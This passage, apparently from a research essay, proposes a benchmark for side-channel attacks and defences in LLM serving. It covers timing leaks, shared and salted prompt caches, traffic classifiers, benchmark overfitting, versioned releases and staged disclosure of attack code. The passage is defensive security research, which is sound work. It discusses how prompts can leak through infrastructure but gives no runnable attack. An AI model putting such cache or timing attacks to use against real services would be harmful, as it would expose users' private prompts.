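Testing six conditions at three levels of load, with two kinds of answer and 768 trials in each of two worlds, would take 55,296 trials, or about 19 days on one server at 30 seconds per trial. If a defence changes only the timing of output, researchers could save time by applying it to recordings from an unmodified engine, as Sun and Xiao advise. They could add padding and batching to the recordings in a similar way. Only the shared and salted caches would then need separate runs, which would take about six days.

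Researchers would still need some live runs to check these simulations, because users may send their next message later when an answer is delayed. They should also run the conditions in random order, so that a gradual change in the server isn't mistaken for the effect of a defence. For each defence, they would retrain the attacks and measure the overhead on the same requests.

The results would apply to one model, engine and GPU. Repeating the experiment with a different GPU, then a different engine, would show which findings hold more widely.

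### Objections to a standard

The most serious objection to a shared benchmark is that people will tune their work to it. Mirage's detector partly relies on lists similar to those behind its test prompts. Even honest competition can inflate scores. If 100 classifiers each had a true accuracy of about 95.7% and made independent errors on 600 test traces, the best score would be about two percentage points too high by chance.

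A hidden test set reduces this problem if the organisers also limit the number of submissions. For network traffic, they can run each classifier on unpublished traces. For caches, they would have to run the attack or defence on their own server with unpublished prompts. In a related check, MLPerf changes the random numbers that determine the requests and measures performance again.

Serving engines also change quickly, so a benchmark may soon test software that few providers use. Sun and Xiao needed two versions of vLLM for one paper, 0.26 for their main tests and 0.8.5 for CacheSolidarity. Versioned releases of the benchmark are a reasonable answer. Organisers would keep each old system runnable and test several attacks on both old and new releases, so that researchers could separate progress in attacks from changes in the engine.

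A standard can also narrow the search for new leaks. If an earlier benchmark had scored only the response to the attacker's guess, hiding that response would have looked like a complete defence. An open division would let researchers submit new signals. Once others confirmed one, the organisers could add it to the next release and retest existing defences.

Publishing attack code helps other researchers check results, but it can also help attackers. Fayolle and colleagues recommend releasing code unless that would be unethical, for example because no mitigation exists, and giving the reason if it is withheld. Organisers could first publish the specification, scoring program and laboratory traces, and share the attack code only with reviewers and affected providers. They could release the code to the public after providers have had time to respond.

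The released program could also be limited to the benchmark's own server, though this is modest protection because a skilled person could remove the limit. Staged access also keeps outsiders from fully checking a result while the code is private. Setting a fixed date to review each restriction would keep a temporary delay from becoming permanent.
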